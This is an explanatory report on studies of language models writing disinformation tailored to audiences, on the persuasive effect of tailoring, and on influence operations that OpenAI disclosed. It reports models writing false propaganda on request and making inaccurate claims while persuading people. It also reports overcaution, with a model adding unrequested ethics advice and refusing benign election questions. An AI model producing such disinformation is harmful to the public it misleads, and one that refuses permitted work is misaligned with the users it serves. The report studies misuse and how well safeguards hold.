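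The share of articles that Mistral NeMo refused to write or marked with a warning fell from about 12 percent for generic requests to 4 percent for requests tailored to a particular group. This should worry developers. Tailored requests are, if anything, more harmful, so a safeguard that responded to harm would stop them more often. However, the tailored requests were also longer and contained other instructions, so the profile itself may not have caused the drop.

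English had the lowest compliance rate, 75.6 percent, when the request named no audience. With an audience profile, the English rate rose to 83.5 percent, above Russian (up from 76.5 to 80.4) and Hindi (unchanged at about 80), and slightly below Portuguese (up from 80.7 to 84.0).

Leite and colleagues also found that nearly every model gave the most refusals in Russian and the fewest in Portuguese and Hindi. But their collection holds twice as many Russian texts as Hindi or Portuguese ones, which may explain part of the difference. Stories about religion, health and crime led to more refusals than stories about the economy. The study also lists names that often led to refusals, including Zelensky, Adolf Hitler and Nazism, each at 54.80 percent. The identical figures suggest that all three names come from the same story, in which case the figures are weak evidence that the names themselves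 caused the refusals.

Whether a model writes a false story on request can depend on the country the story is about, as well as the country of its readers. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) inserted people and places from 195 countries into 440 false claims and asked Llama 3.3 to write articles based on them. In English, the model wrote about 66 percent of the requested articles about the United States and 83 percent of those about Eswatini. It generally complied more often when the country was poorer. In a smaller test in eight languages, Llama 3.3 wrote nearly everything requested in Nepali. GPT-4o, however, refused more often in Igbo than in most of the other languages, so protection is not always weaker in small languages.

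### What changed in the wording

The models were most successful at tailoring articles to a country. Grok-2 did so in 99.4 percent of cases, and even Mistral NeMo, a much smaller model, did so in 93.1 percent. Most models were least successful with generation, which Mistral NeMo reflected in only 30.3 percent of its articles. A model can work in a country by naming a city or a politician, but it is less obvious how to make a text about a fake bank failure sound right to a 50-year-old.

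Human readers rated the tailoring lower than the automatic scores did. Of the 270 annotated articles that came without a warning, they classed 120 (44 percent) as tailored. The model scores in the table average 62 percent, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Tailored articles mentioned more people, places and organizations than untailored ones, an average of 2.05 compared with 1.51. They also used more persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. A separate classifier detected an average of 4.28 different techniques per tailored text, compared with 3.01 per untailored text. Articles for far-right and far-left readers contained more techniques (4.51 and 4.44) than articles for centrists (3.93).

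The team also counted words by category in the English texts. Tailored texts used more words of belonging, such as "we" and "community". Texts for baby boomers used many more words about memory and nostalgia, a difference of about one standard deviation. Texts for the youngest two generations used internet slang and stressed the present. Moral language stood out in texts for the far left, while labels for social groups stood out in texts for the right and far right.

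These comparisons left out any text that Qwen had classed as not tailored. A text that names Texas is more likely to be classed as tailored to Americans, so this exclusion accounts for part of the increase in place names. The increase in persuasion techniques was largest for India (5.52) and Brazil (5.01), but the baseline of 3.01 is an average over all four languages. If the classifier finds more techniques in Hindi and Portuguese whatever the audience, the audience profile did not cause the whole increase.

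Leite and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models optimize stories to be as persuasive as possible for each audience. They counted rhetorical devices but did not show the articles to the people described in the profiles, a limitation they acknowledge. A version of the water rumor for retired residents could mention heart medication, recall the old reservoir and often say "we" without convincing any of them. It might even put off readers who notice the attempt to sound like them.

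### Seven groups, three platforms and the detectors

In an earlier and smaller study, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) rated articles on a four-point scale that did include a separate score for tailoring that sounded forced or illogical. They used six models and six false stories, for example that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs or that the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. The seven target groups were students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals.

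Three language models rated most of the 2,268 articles as well tailored, and their average ratings correlated strongly (0.76) with those of five human annotators. Articles for European conservatives scored highest and those for students and city dwellers lowest, perhaps because there are fewer clichés about city dwellers. In the larger study, models also reflected political leanings more easily than age. Describing a group in detail worked better than just naming it.

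Models refused less often when requests said more about the audience. Zugecova and colleagues report that refusals fell from 5.2 percent when the request gave no audience to 4.5 percent when it named a group and 3.5 percent when it described one. Leite and colleagues therefore treat this effect as much smaller than their own effect of four percentage points. But the three figures add up to about 13 percent, the refusal rate across all the articles, so each is probably a share of all the articles, not of the third produced by that kind of request. If so, the refusal rate fell from about 16 percent to between 10 and 11 percent, and the two studies found effects of similar size.

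Most of that decline comes from Gemma 2, which accounted for more than 80 percent of all refusals in this study. In the later study, compliance rose most for a smaller version of Gemma 2. GPT-4o almost never refused in this study, so its refusal rate had little room to fall.

Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, used the same six stories to test 16 open-weight models in ten mostly Central European languages. The models wrote 17,280 social media posts, each for European conservatives, city dwellers or no particular group, and for Mastodon, Telegram or X. Tailoring to a platform means matching its usual style and length. The models did this somewhat better than tailoring to a group, with at least some tailoring in 47 percent of texts for platforms and 37 percent of texts for groups.

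The differences between languages were larger. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average tailoring score was 1.52 in English, 0.99 in German and 0.60 in Estonian. Mistral NeMo scored 2.31 in English but only 0.32 in Estonian. In the eight languages other than English and German, almost a third of the texts contained stray material such as leftover code or instructions. A quarter of the Slovak texts did not match the requested language, which an operator who can't read Slovak would have trouble noticing.

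So most of these models could not yet tailor disinformation in every language at little cost, though the best ones nearly could. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored at least 1.9 in all ten languages.

Refusals were most common in English, at 19 percent, and ranged from 5 to 13 percent in the other languages. Newer models in the same family often refused less. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused 32 percent of requests, while Llama 3.3, at the same size, refused 1 percent. The refusal rate of the large Gemma models fell from 21 to 3 percent between generations, although Gemma 3 added a disclaimer to 44 percent of its texts. Half the requests were for posts against the false story, so these rates are not comparable with those in the other two studies. Among the posts meant to rebut a story, about as many supported it as opposed it. Macko suspects that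 the way the requests described the stories led the models to support them.

Both studies also ran the texts through detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. In the English news articles from Zugecova and colleagues, three detectors caught an average of 90.9 percent of generic texts and 87.7 percent of those tailored with a detailed description. The best detector caught 99.6 percent of each kind. Tailoring made detection a little harder, but an operator could not have relied on it to hide the articles.

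Social media posts were harder to recognize, and Macko's detectors caught 77 percent of them. Naming a target group did not lower the rate, which was 75 percent with no group, 76 percent for city dwellers and 78 percent for conservatives. But requesting a group does not guarantee a tailored text. After Macko removed refusals and garbled texts, detection fell as tailoring improved, from 80 to 72 percent for groups and from 93 to 67 percent for platforms.

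The posts may escape detection for reasons other than tailoring. Posts for X are short, so detectors have less text to analyze. The models that tailor well also write well in other respects. Detectors caught only 37 percent of the English posts by the larger Gemma 3, which was among the best at tailoring, but a better model would probably escape detection more often even if it wrote the same post for everyone.

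### Local election falsehoods in Britain

The first large test of this kind on election content covered models from 2019 to early 2024, and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) sent 13 models 2,200 requests set in the United Kingdom. Some were for false voting information for 50 towns, such as a changed polling date, and others were for claims about 50 members of Parliament, such as an accusation of misusing campaign funds. The models had to write news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts and replies.

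The requests specified the politics of the supposed author, not the reader, so they tested fake identities more than tailoring. Only three models (Llama 2 and two early Google models, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10 percent of requests in either category. All three refused more often when the supposed author was right-wing than left-wing, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Models that refused the harmful requests also tended to refuse some ordinary questions about elections.

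The team then asked 2,340 people in Britain to guess whether a human or a machine had written each text. For nine of the 13 models, participants judged the model's texts to be human more than half the time, and Llama 3 had the highest rate, at 62 percent. Texts that needed local detail were less convincing. On average across the models, 44 percent of texts about a changed voting date in London passed as human, compared with 53 percent of left-wing posts about a politician. A text can pass as human without being believed, since a Londoner who is sure that a real neighbor wrote the post about the new date can still check the polling card.

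### Models from 2026

The eight models that Leite and colleagues tested were the latest available in December 2024, and developers have since replaced them. The largest test of 2026 models, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use audience profiles, but it shows how much refusals still depend on the developer. The researchers asked 17 models for social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. They dropped claims that a fact-check found to be true, but kept some that nobody could verify. As a control, they requested posts about harmless political facts, such as Finland joining NATO.

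The table shows eight of the models in July 2026. A post counts only if its version of the claim is at least as harmful as the original.

| Model | Posts promoting state-linked claims (%) | Posts on harmless facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 |
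| Gemma 4 31B | 78 | 97 |
| Mistral's Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 |

Claude's low figures partly reflect caution about politics in general. Haiku 4.5 often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to posts on harmless facts, and the automatic judge counted those posts as watered down. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35 percent of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. The Ministral models added invented details in more than 60 percent of their responses. Newer models were not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13 percent of requests, compared with about 3 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

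Other recent tests found large differences between models. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* gives vulnerability scores from 5.75 to 80 percent for eight models. An Estonian benchmark described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* put Claude models at the top and Mistral's in the bottom third. However, it tested how models answer questions rather than what they write on request.

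The percentages from different studies can't be compared directly, because researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) classes a request for campaign material aimed at different demographic groups as borderline, partly because a reply might be too generic to break any rule. A test that counted every reply to such a request as a failure would make the same model look less safe than a test that counted only well-tailored replies.

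InfoOps Bench used only English and gave models no audience profiles, so it can't show whether refusals in 2026 are still weaker in other languages or when a prompt describes an audience. Such weaknesses would matter mainly for products whose safeguards otherwise work, such as Claude. An operator willing to use an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 would have much less need to exploit them, because Gemma 4 wrote 78 percent of the requested posts without an audience profile.

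## Does tailoring make a message more persuasive? Survey experiments and a live advertising trial

The tests in the last two sections show that models will write a false story for a chosen audience, but hardly anyone from those audiences read the stories. Other researchers have tested tailored messages on readers, mostly using ordinary political arguments. In most of these experiments, a tailored message persuaded people about as well as a good message written for everyone. Several of the papers call tailoring "microtargeting" because the survey automatically gives each person the message written for them.

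### Tailored, generic and wrongly tailored messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) surveyed 8,587 Americans and had GPT-4 write arguments for them during the survey. Participants first reported ten traits, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word argument on one of four political issues, tailored to between one and nine of their traits. A second group read an untailored argument, a third read one tailored to traits they didn't have, and a control group read nothing.

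Support for the position was 6.2 percentage points higher than in the control group after the untailored argument, 4.8 points higher after the tailored one, and 3.1 points higher after the wrongly tailored one. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring hurts overall. But the tailored argument did worse than the untailored one on two of the issues. On sanctions against China, it raised support by 7.3 points, compared with 11.9 for the untailored one. Tailoring to more traits made no clear difference. People aged 46 or older responded more to the tailored arguments than younger people did.

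Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may be the ones that appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes. It may also write for a stereotype and put off the members who don't fit it. They had tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) they stressed that they expected other experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

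A small German experiment found the same order. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, Behl and Zarbock (2025) had GPT-4o argue against the existing views of 271 people on topics such as nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. On a nine-point scale, average agreement was 3.22 after untailored arguments, 3.05 after tailored ones, and 2.95 after arguments written for someone with the opposite politics. Again, the difference between tailored and untailored arguments could be due to chance.

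*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in a generic message, a tailored message or a six-turn conversation. Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. The team found that the tailored texts differed in presentation but made much the same core arguments, which may be why they did no better.

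Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, seem to have found the opposite. In four studies with 440 to 804 people each, British participants rated political ads and answered questions about their openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty. Two studies used real Facebook ads, and two used versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants found ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, but the effect was small. Ratings fell by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch. The effect was smaller still for ChatGPT's ads and narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-3's.

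Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. Their simulation counts people as persuaded if their rating of an ad crosses the middle of the scale, but the studies didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about the issue.

They also compared matched ads with mismatched ads but not with a generic version, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, the correctly tailored argument did 1.7 points better than the wrongly tailored one and 1.4 points worse than the untailored one, although neither gap was statistically significant. Without the untailored group, tailoring would have looked mildly helpful. The comparison with a generic message is the one that matters in practice, because an operator can always send that message to everyone.

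The same figures suggest that guessing wrong about the reader can make a message less persuasive. An audience profile such as "far-right millennial in Brazil" will be a poor fit for many of the people it supposedly describes.

Simchon and colleagues proposed warning people about ads that match their personality unusually closely. A later study appears to have found such warnings insufficient, judging by its title, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

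### Debating an opponent who knows who you are

The result most often cited as evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

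When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people without such facts. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so the share of people who agreed more rose by less than 81.2 percent. If 30 out of 100 people agreed more with a human opponent, for example, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44 people out of 100, a gain of 14 percentage points. If only 10 in 100 agreed more with a human opponent, the same increase in odds would give 17 in 100, a gain of 7 points.

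Salvi and colleagues also report that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644.

Both figures compare an informed GPT-4 with an uninformed human, so they combine the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a person with a model. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) puts the increase in odds at 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a decrease of 2.9 percent to an increase of 127.6 percent. If 30 in 100 people agreed with an uninformed GPT-4, the best estimate is that 39 would agree with an informed one, with an interval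 from 29 to 49.

So with only 150 debates of each kind, the results neither establish a benefit from tailoring nor rule out a large one. The original figure of 81.2 percent still circulates as evidence for tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as confirming how much personalization matters.

Tailoring might help more in these debates than elsewhere because the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, and choosing the right argument probably matters more when there is room for only one. They suspect that the six facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because they found no real difference in its writing style.

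### Facts did more than profiles

The most precise estimate comes from a much larger set of experiments, which *Science* published in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to tell the model what the participant already thought and why. The other two used this kind of information, plus traits like age and party, to train the model or to select the most promising of several replies.

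On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation, and no method added more than 1 point. With so many participants, even this small gain is distinguishable from zero. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
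| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring increased the effect by about a twentieth. In the water example from the first section, where 40 of 2,000 readers came to believe the rumor, the same proportional increase would add two believers.

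However, the models without personal information could still respond to what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored. Once a pregnant woman has told a chatbot her worries, also giving it her age and party may make it little more persuasive. The figure is less informative about posts and ads, where the model has only the profile to work from.

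Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the claims also became less accurate. When the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 percent. Most of the models had only been told to persuade people, and the inaccurate claims were not deliberate disinformation.

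Later experiments support the idea that quantity matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, writing an average of 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the team limited a model to human message length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since received coaching.

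### Opinions, actions and lasting effects

Most of these experiments measured opinions a few minutes after the message. In the *Science* experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the gain from tailoring fades at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would be left, but the published results don't show whether it does.

A change in opinion also doesn't necessarily change a vote. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) describe a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a survey scale. Most people who move a few points will still vote the same way. When Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether they would vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for, the tailored message again had no clear advantage over the generic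 one.

A strategy that changes people's opinions may not change their behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used language models to try to persuade 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying information about the issue changed opinions most but was the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

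Nearly all the weak results for tailoring concern opinions. The petition experiments did not compare tailored with generic messages, but they mean that those results may not apply to actions. This gap matters because a lot of disinformation is meant to make people do something. A false polling date, for example, works if one party's supporters stay at home on election day, whatever they think of the candidates.

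### A trial with real advertisements

Survey participants are paid to read the message, but an operator has to get people to notice it. Tailoring might help with that even if it doesn't make the argument more convincing. Apart from a Reddit experiment covered in the next section, the test closest to a real campaign is in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, a paper by El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues from the 2026 ICWSM conference on web and social media. They ran model-written ads for a *Guardian* travel article on Meta's platforms in Britain.

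Each ad targeted women, men, adults aged 18 to 24, or people aged 55 and over. The models tailored the ads in three ways. Some ads addressed the group directly or imitated its tone. Others added themes that the article didn't contain, such as nostalgia for older readers. The rest emphasized parts of the article that the group might like. For comparison, each group's campaign also included one ad with general text and one with only a picture. Between 482 and 816 people saw each ad.

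The table shows the percentage of those people who liked, shared, saved or otherwise reacted to it.

| Version of the ad | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| General text | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Tailored tone | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Added themes | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Different emphasis | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that tailoring did not consistently increase engagement, and that a tailored tone reduced it among older people. That is a fair summary, but it leaves open the possibility that tailoring helps with some groups. Their statistical model used the picture-only ad as its baseline, but their table also allows twelve comparisons between tailored and general texts. Compared with the general text, the tailored tone did 6 points better among women and young adults and 5 points worse among older people.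 Each of these gaps alone would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is between 0.01 and 0.02 in a simple test on the published percentages), but none would remain statistically significant after correcting for all twelve comparisons. A larger trial might well find that a tailored tone increases engagement in some groups and reduces it in others.

The claim about older people also has two caveats. In the campaign aimed at them, the tailored tone did worse than the general text but no worse than the picture alone. The statistical model also seems to pool all four campaigns, so the older people in it probably include some who saw ads written for men or women.

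Each percentage comes from a single ad, so a badly written sentence could account for any of them. The groups were also not properly randomized, because Meta split the audience between the five ads but its system still chose who within each part saw the ad.

The team also asked 800 people from the same four groups which ad they preferred. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general text, which had no advantage in the live trial. Older people thought others their age would like the tailored tone best, but it got the fewest reactions of any text they saw. These ratings predicted behavior poorly, and Simchon and colleagues relied on similar ones.

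### Why an auction can favor some wording

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, advertisers compete in an auction for space on the screen. Meta picks the winner based on each advertiser's bid, how likely the person is to engage with the ad, and the ad's quality. The engagement estimate depends partly on the ad's text, so changing the wording can change which ad wins.

A simplified auction with invented numbers shows how. An advertiser bids 25 cents per engagement on both a general ad and a tailored one. The platform predicts that a certain 20-year-old has a 20 percent chance of reacting to the general ad and a 26 percent chance of reacting to the tailored one. It multiplies bid by probability, which values the general ad at 5 cents and the tailored one at 6.5 cents. Against a competing ad valued at 6 cents, only the tailored ad would win. Either would beat one valued at 4.5 cents. If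 the advertiser then pays 4.5 cents to show whichever ad it entered, and the predictions are right, each engagement costs an average of 22.5 cents with the general ad and 17.3 cents with the tailored one.

In the trial, the best tailored ad for each group cost less per engagement than the general text. The difference was largest for young adults, at 10 cents for the tailored ad and 13 cents for the general text. El Fraihi and colleagues say this shows that the delivery system favors tailored ads even when people don't engage with them more.

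Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the tailored ads got more reactions for the same money. Multiplying the cost per engagement by the engagement rate gives a rough cost per person reached, if each person who reacted did so once. This is 2.6 cents for both ads in the young adults' campaign, nearly the same for both in the men's and older people's campaigns, and slightly higher for the tailored ad in the women's campaign. So Meta probably didn't charge less to show the tailored ads, and the differences in engagement may be due to chance.

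The evidence that wording affects who sees an ad is stronger. The system makes a separate prediction for each person, so a text that seems aimed at women can win more of the auctions to reach women and fewer of those to reach men, without any instruction from the advertiser. To test this, the team ran each text 30 times with no targeting by age, sex or interests, on a budget of €10 each time, and let the system choose the audience for 12 hours. The table shows the median percentage of viewers who belonged to the intended group.

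| Ad written for | Picture only | Tailored tone | Added themes | Different emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.4 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Men | 62.7 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Aged 55+ | 14.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

The right wording raised the share of women in the audience by 8 percentage points, so an audience of the same size included about 22 percent more women. The best version for young adults raised their share by about 20 percent. Both gains are larger than the 5 percent that personal information added to persuasion in the *Science* experiments. Tailoring an ad may therefore increase its reach within the intended group more than its effect on each person.

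But two of the three texts for older people cut their share of the audience by more than 40 percent. Only Meta could establish why. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that the system had already rated the article a poor match for older people, and that references to age made the ad seem even less relevant. Or the system may have learned from early reactions. That would explain the result for the ad with a tailored tone, which older people rarely engaged with in the first trial, but not for the ad with added themes, which they engaged with as much as any.

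The picture-only baseline is not ideal, because adding any text might change the audience. Comparing the ads written for men with those written for women avoids this problem, since only the wording differed. With a tailored tone, men made up 64 percent of viewers for the ads written for men and 54 percent for those written for women.

Advertisers can usually ask a platform to show an ad to women, which should work much better than relying on the ad's wording to reach them. But Meta's newer system treats some of these requests as suggestions and may show the ad to other people. Using wording to influence who sees an ad matters most where a platform or the law limits targeting, as some rules on political advertising do. It also makes tailoring harder to distinguish from microtargeting, because the wording helps choose the recipients.

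### How much of this applies to disinformation

Almost none of the messages in these experiments were disinformation, because researchers can't ethically spread dangerous falsehoods to test how well they work. El Fraihi and colleagues checked their ads for accuracy, and Behl and Zarbock avoided emotional topics.

The *Science* experiments included one test of fabrication. The team told a version of Llama 3.1 to invent information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions differed very little. Across all the experiments, the team found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people better than accurate ones. This offers limited reassurance, because a propagandist with an untrue story has no accurate evidence for it and only needs invented evidence to work about as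 well.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which the effect of deceptive arguments by language models depended on what participants already thought, how much they knew about the topic and how involved they were in it. If that holds more widely, finding receptive readers may matter more than tailoring the wording to each reader.

Tailoring might help some false claims more than it helps the policy arguments in the surveys. The case for sanctions against China is much the same for a young parent and a retired person, but the tap-water rumor would worry them for different reasons. A version written for parents might therefore make a parent stop scrolling. The surveys can't measure that effect because they make everyone read the message. The advertising trial could have measured it, but it used a travel article, which gives nobody an urgent reason to stop.

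The steering effect seems the most likely to carry over, because the auction responds to predicted engagement, and a false claim can attract engagement as well as a true one. An ad with a false claim would still have to pass Meta's review. Ordinary posts don't go through an auction, but the algorithms that rank them also estimate what each person will react to. The trial did not test whether tailored wording steers those posts toward the intended readers.

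## Social media accounts: why posts from one batch got 57 views and 150,000

Most influence operations post from accounts they control and rely on followers, ranking algorithms and other people's reposts to spread their posts. A case from February 2026 nearly isolates the account's effect on reach, because one person had one model write all the posts in a single request.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation the company named "Fish Food". OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a network on Telegram and X that praises Russia and criticizes Ukraine. The users mostly wrote their requests in Russian and asked for texts chiefly in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these texts appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also ordered batches of short English comments. OpenAI's investigators found exact copies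 of these on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection with Rybar, but could not establish how they got there.

One request produced seven tweets, and the investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The table compares the most-viewed and least-viewed tweets.

| | Most-seen tweet | Least-seen tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 | about 2,600 |
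| Account's followers (January 26, 2026) | over 600,000 | 827 | about 725 |
| Views per follower | 0.25 | 0.07 | under 4 |

If views had risen in proportion to followers, the tweet from the larger account would have had about 41,000 views. It had 3.6 times as many. That factor combines the effects of everything else that differed between the two tweets, including the wording, the time of day, X's ranking algorithm and luck.

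OpenAI concluded that a post's views probably depended more on how many followers the account had than on the use of AI to write it.

### What six tweets can establish

Follower counts are a reasonable explanation for the gap between 57 views and 150,000. The tweets had the same author, model and request, so they probably differed much less in quality than two tweets picked at random. An account's followers are also the people most likely to have its posts in their feeds.

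But nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. The operator may have given the sharpest text to the biggest account. Large accounts also tend to be older and more active, and whatever attracted this account's 600,000 followers may also be what gets its posts seen. The comparison also uses the two extremes out of six, which makes the contrast as large as possible.

A proper test would use a few hundred such batches and randomly assign each text to an account, so that the better texts appeared equally often on large and small accounts. This would separate the effect of the account from the effect of the text, but not the effect of its follower count from that of its other qualities.

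A model wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship can't explain why some got more views than others. It might still have raised or lowered views on every account, but the batch has no human-written tweets for comparison.

Both numbers in the ratio may also be inflated. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October Bloomberg investigation, which found Russian operators using bots to raise the view counts of fabricated posts on X before the midterm elections. There is no sign that this happened with Fish Food, but the 150,000 views could still overstate how many people saw the post.

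Follower counts can also mislead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI Vague Focus* describes an account with 17,000 followers that was opened in 2014 under another name, used for three days and then left silent until mid-2024. OpenAI suspects that the operators took it over from someone else. In the operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI Sneer Review*, the main account's tweets typically got around 10,000 views, but the operators had written many of the comments themselves. Fake engagement is also easy to buy. In its latest test of the market, NATO StratCom COE received more than 100,000 fake reactions from over 30,000 fake accounts, and it describes such services as inexpensive.

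Rybar's audience does not seem to depend on ChatGPT. Its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and the undeclared accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet picked it up.

The main user's other requests give some idea of what costs money in these campaigns. The user asked for a translation of a list of client services, which included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of amplifiers. Other requests concerned campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That would buy more than 200 million articles at the quarter of a cent each that researchers paid in the 150-profile study. OpenAI found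 no sign that the African campaigns took place.

### Careful planning and almost no audience

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese operations that had the same kind of writing help as Rybar but no accounts comparable to Rybar's.

The operators of the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write English comments and draw comic strips about AI data centers pushing up household electricity bills. These appeared on X next to links to genuine news stories, under hashtags such as #capacityauction. (In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. It is not a term that many people worried about their bills would search for.)

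The operators put more thought into their identities, posing as Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. But they used these identities mainly to write to a YouTuber, apparently a former Chinese police officer living in America. They wanted the YouTuber to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI considers this tactic new. It makes sense as a way to reach more people, because a YouTuber already has viewers, and one successful message could have reached more of them than a hundred fake accounts. OpenAI does not report that any message succeeded.

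The team also had plans for Facebook. In an internal report that they asked ChatGPT to polish, they discussed believable everyday personas, groups, hashtags and paid ads, and proposed testing which topics and formats worked with which audiences. OpenAI found little authentic engagement and no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. But the posts OpenAI shows were on X, and it gives no results for Facebook, so the plan may have failed or the team may never have carried it out.

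The second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons about American trade and technology policy. A related group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. The accounts that OpenAI checked were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X suspended them. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One.

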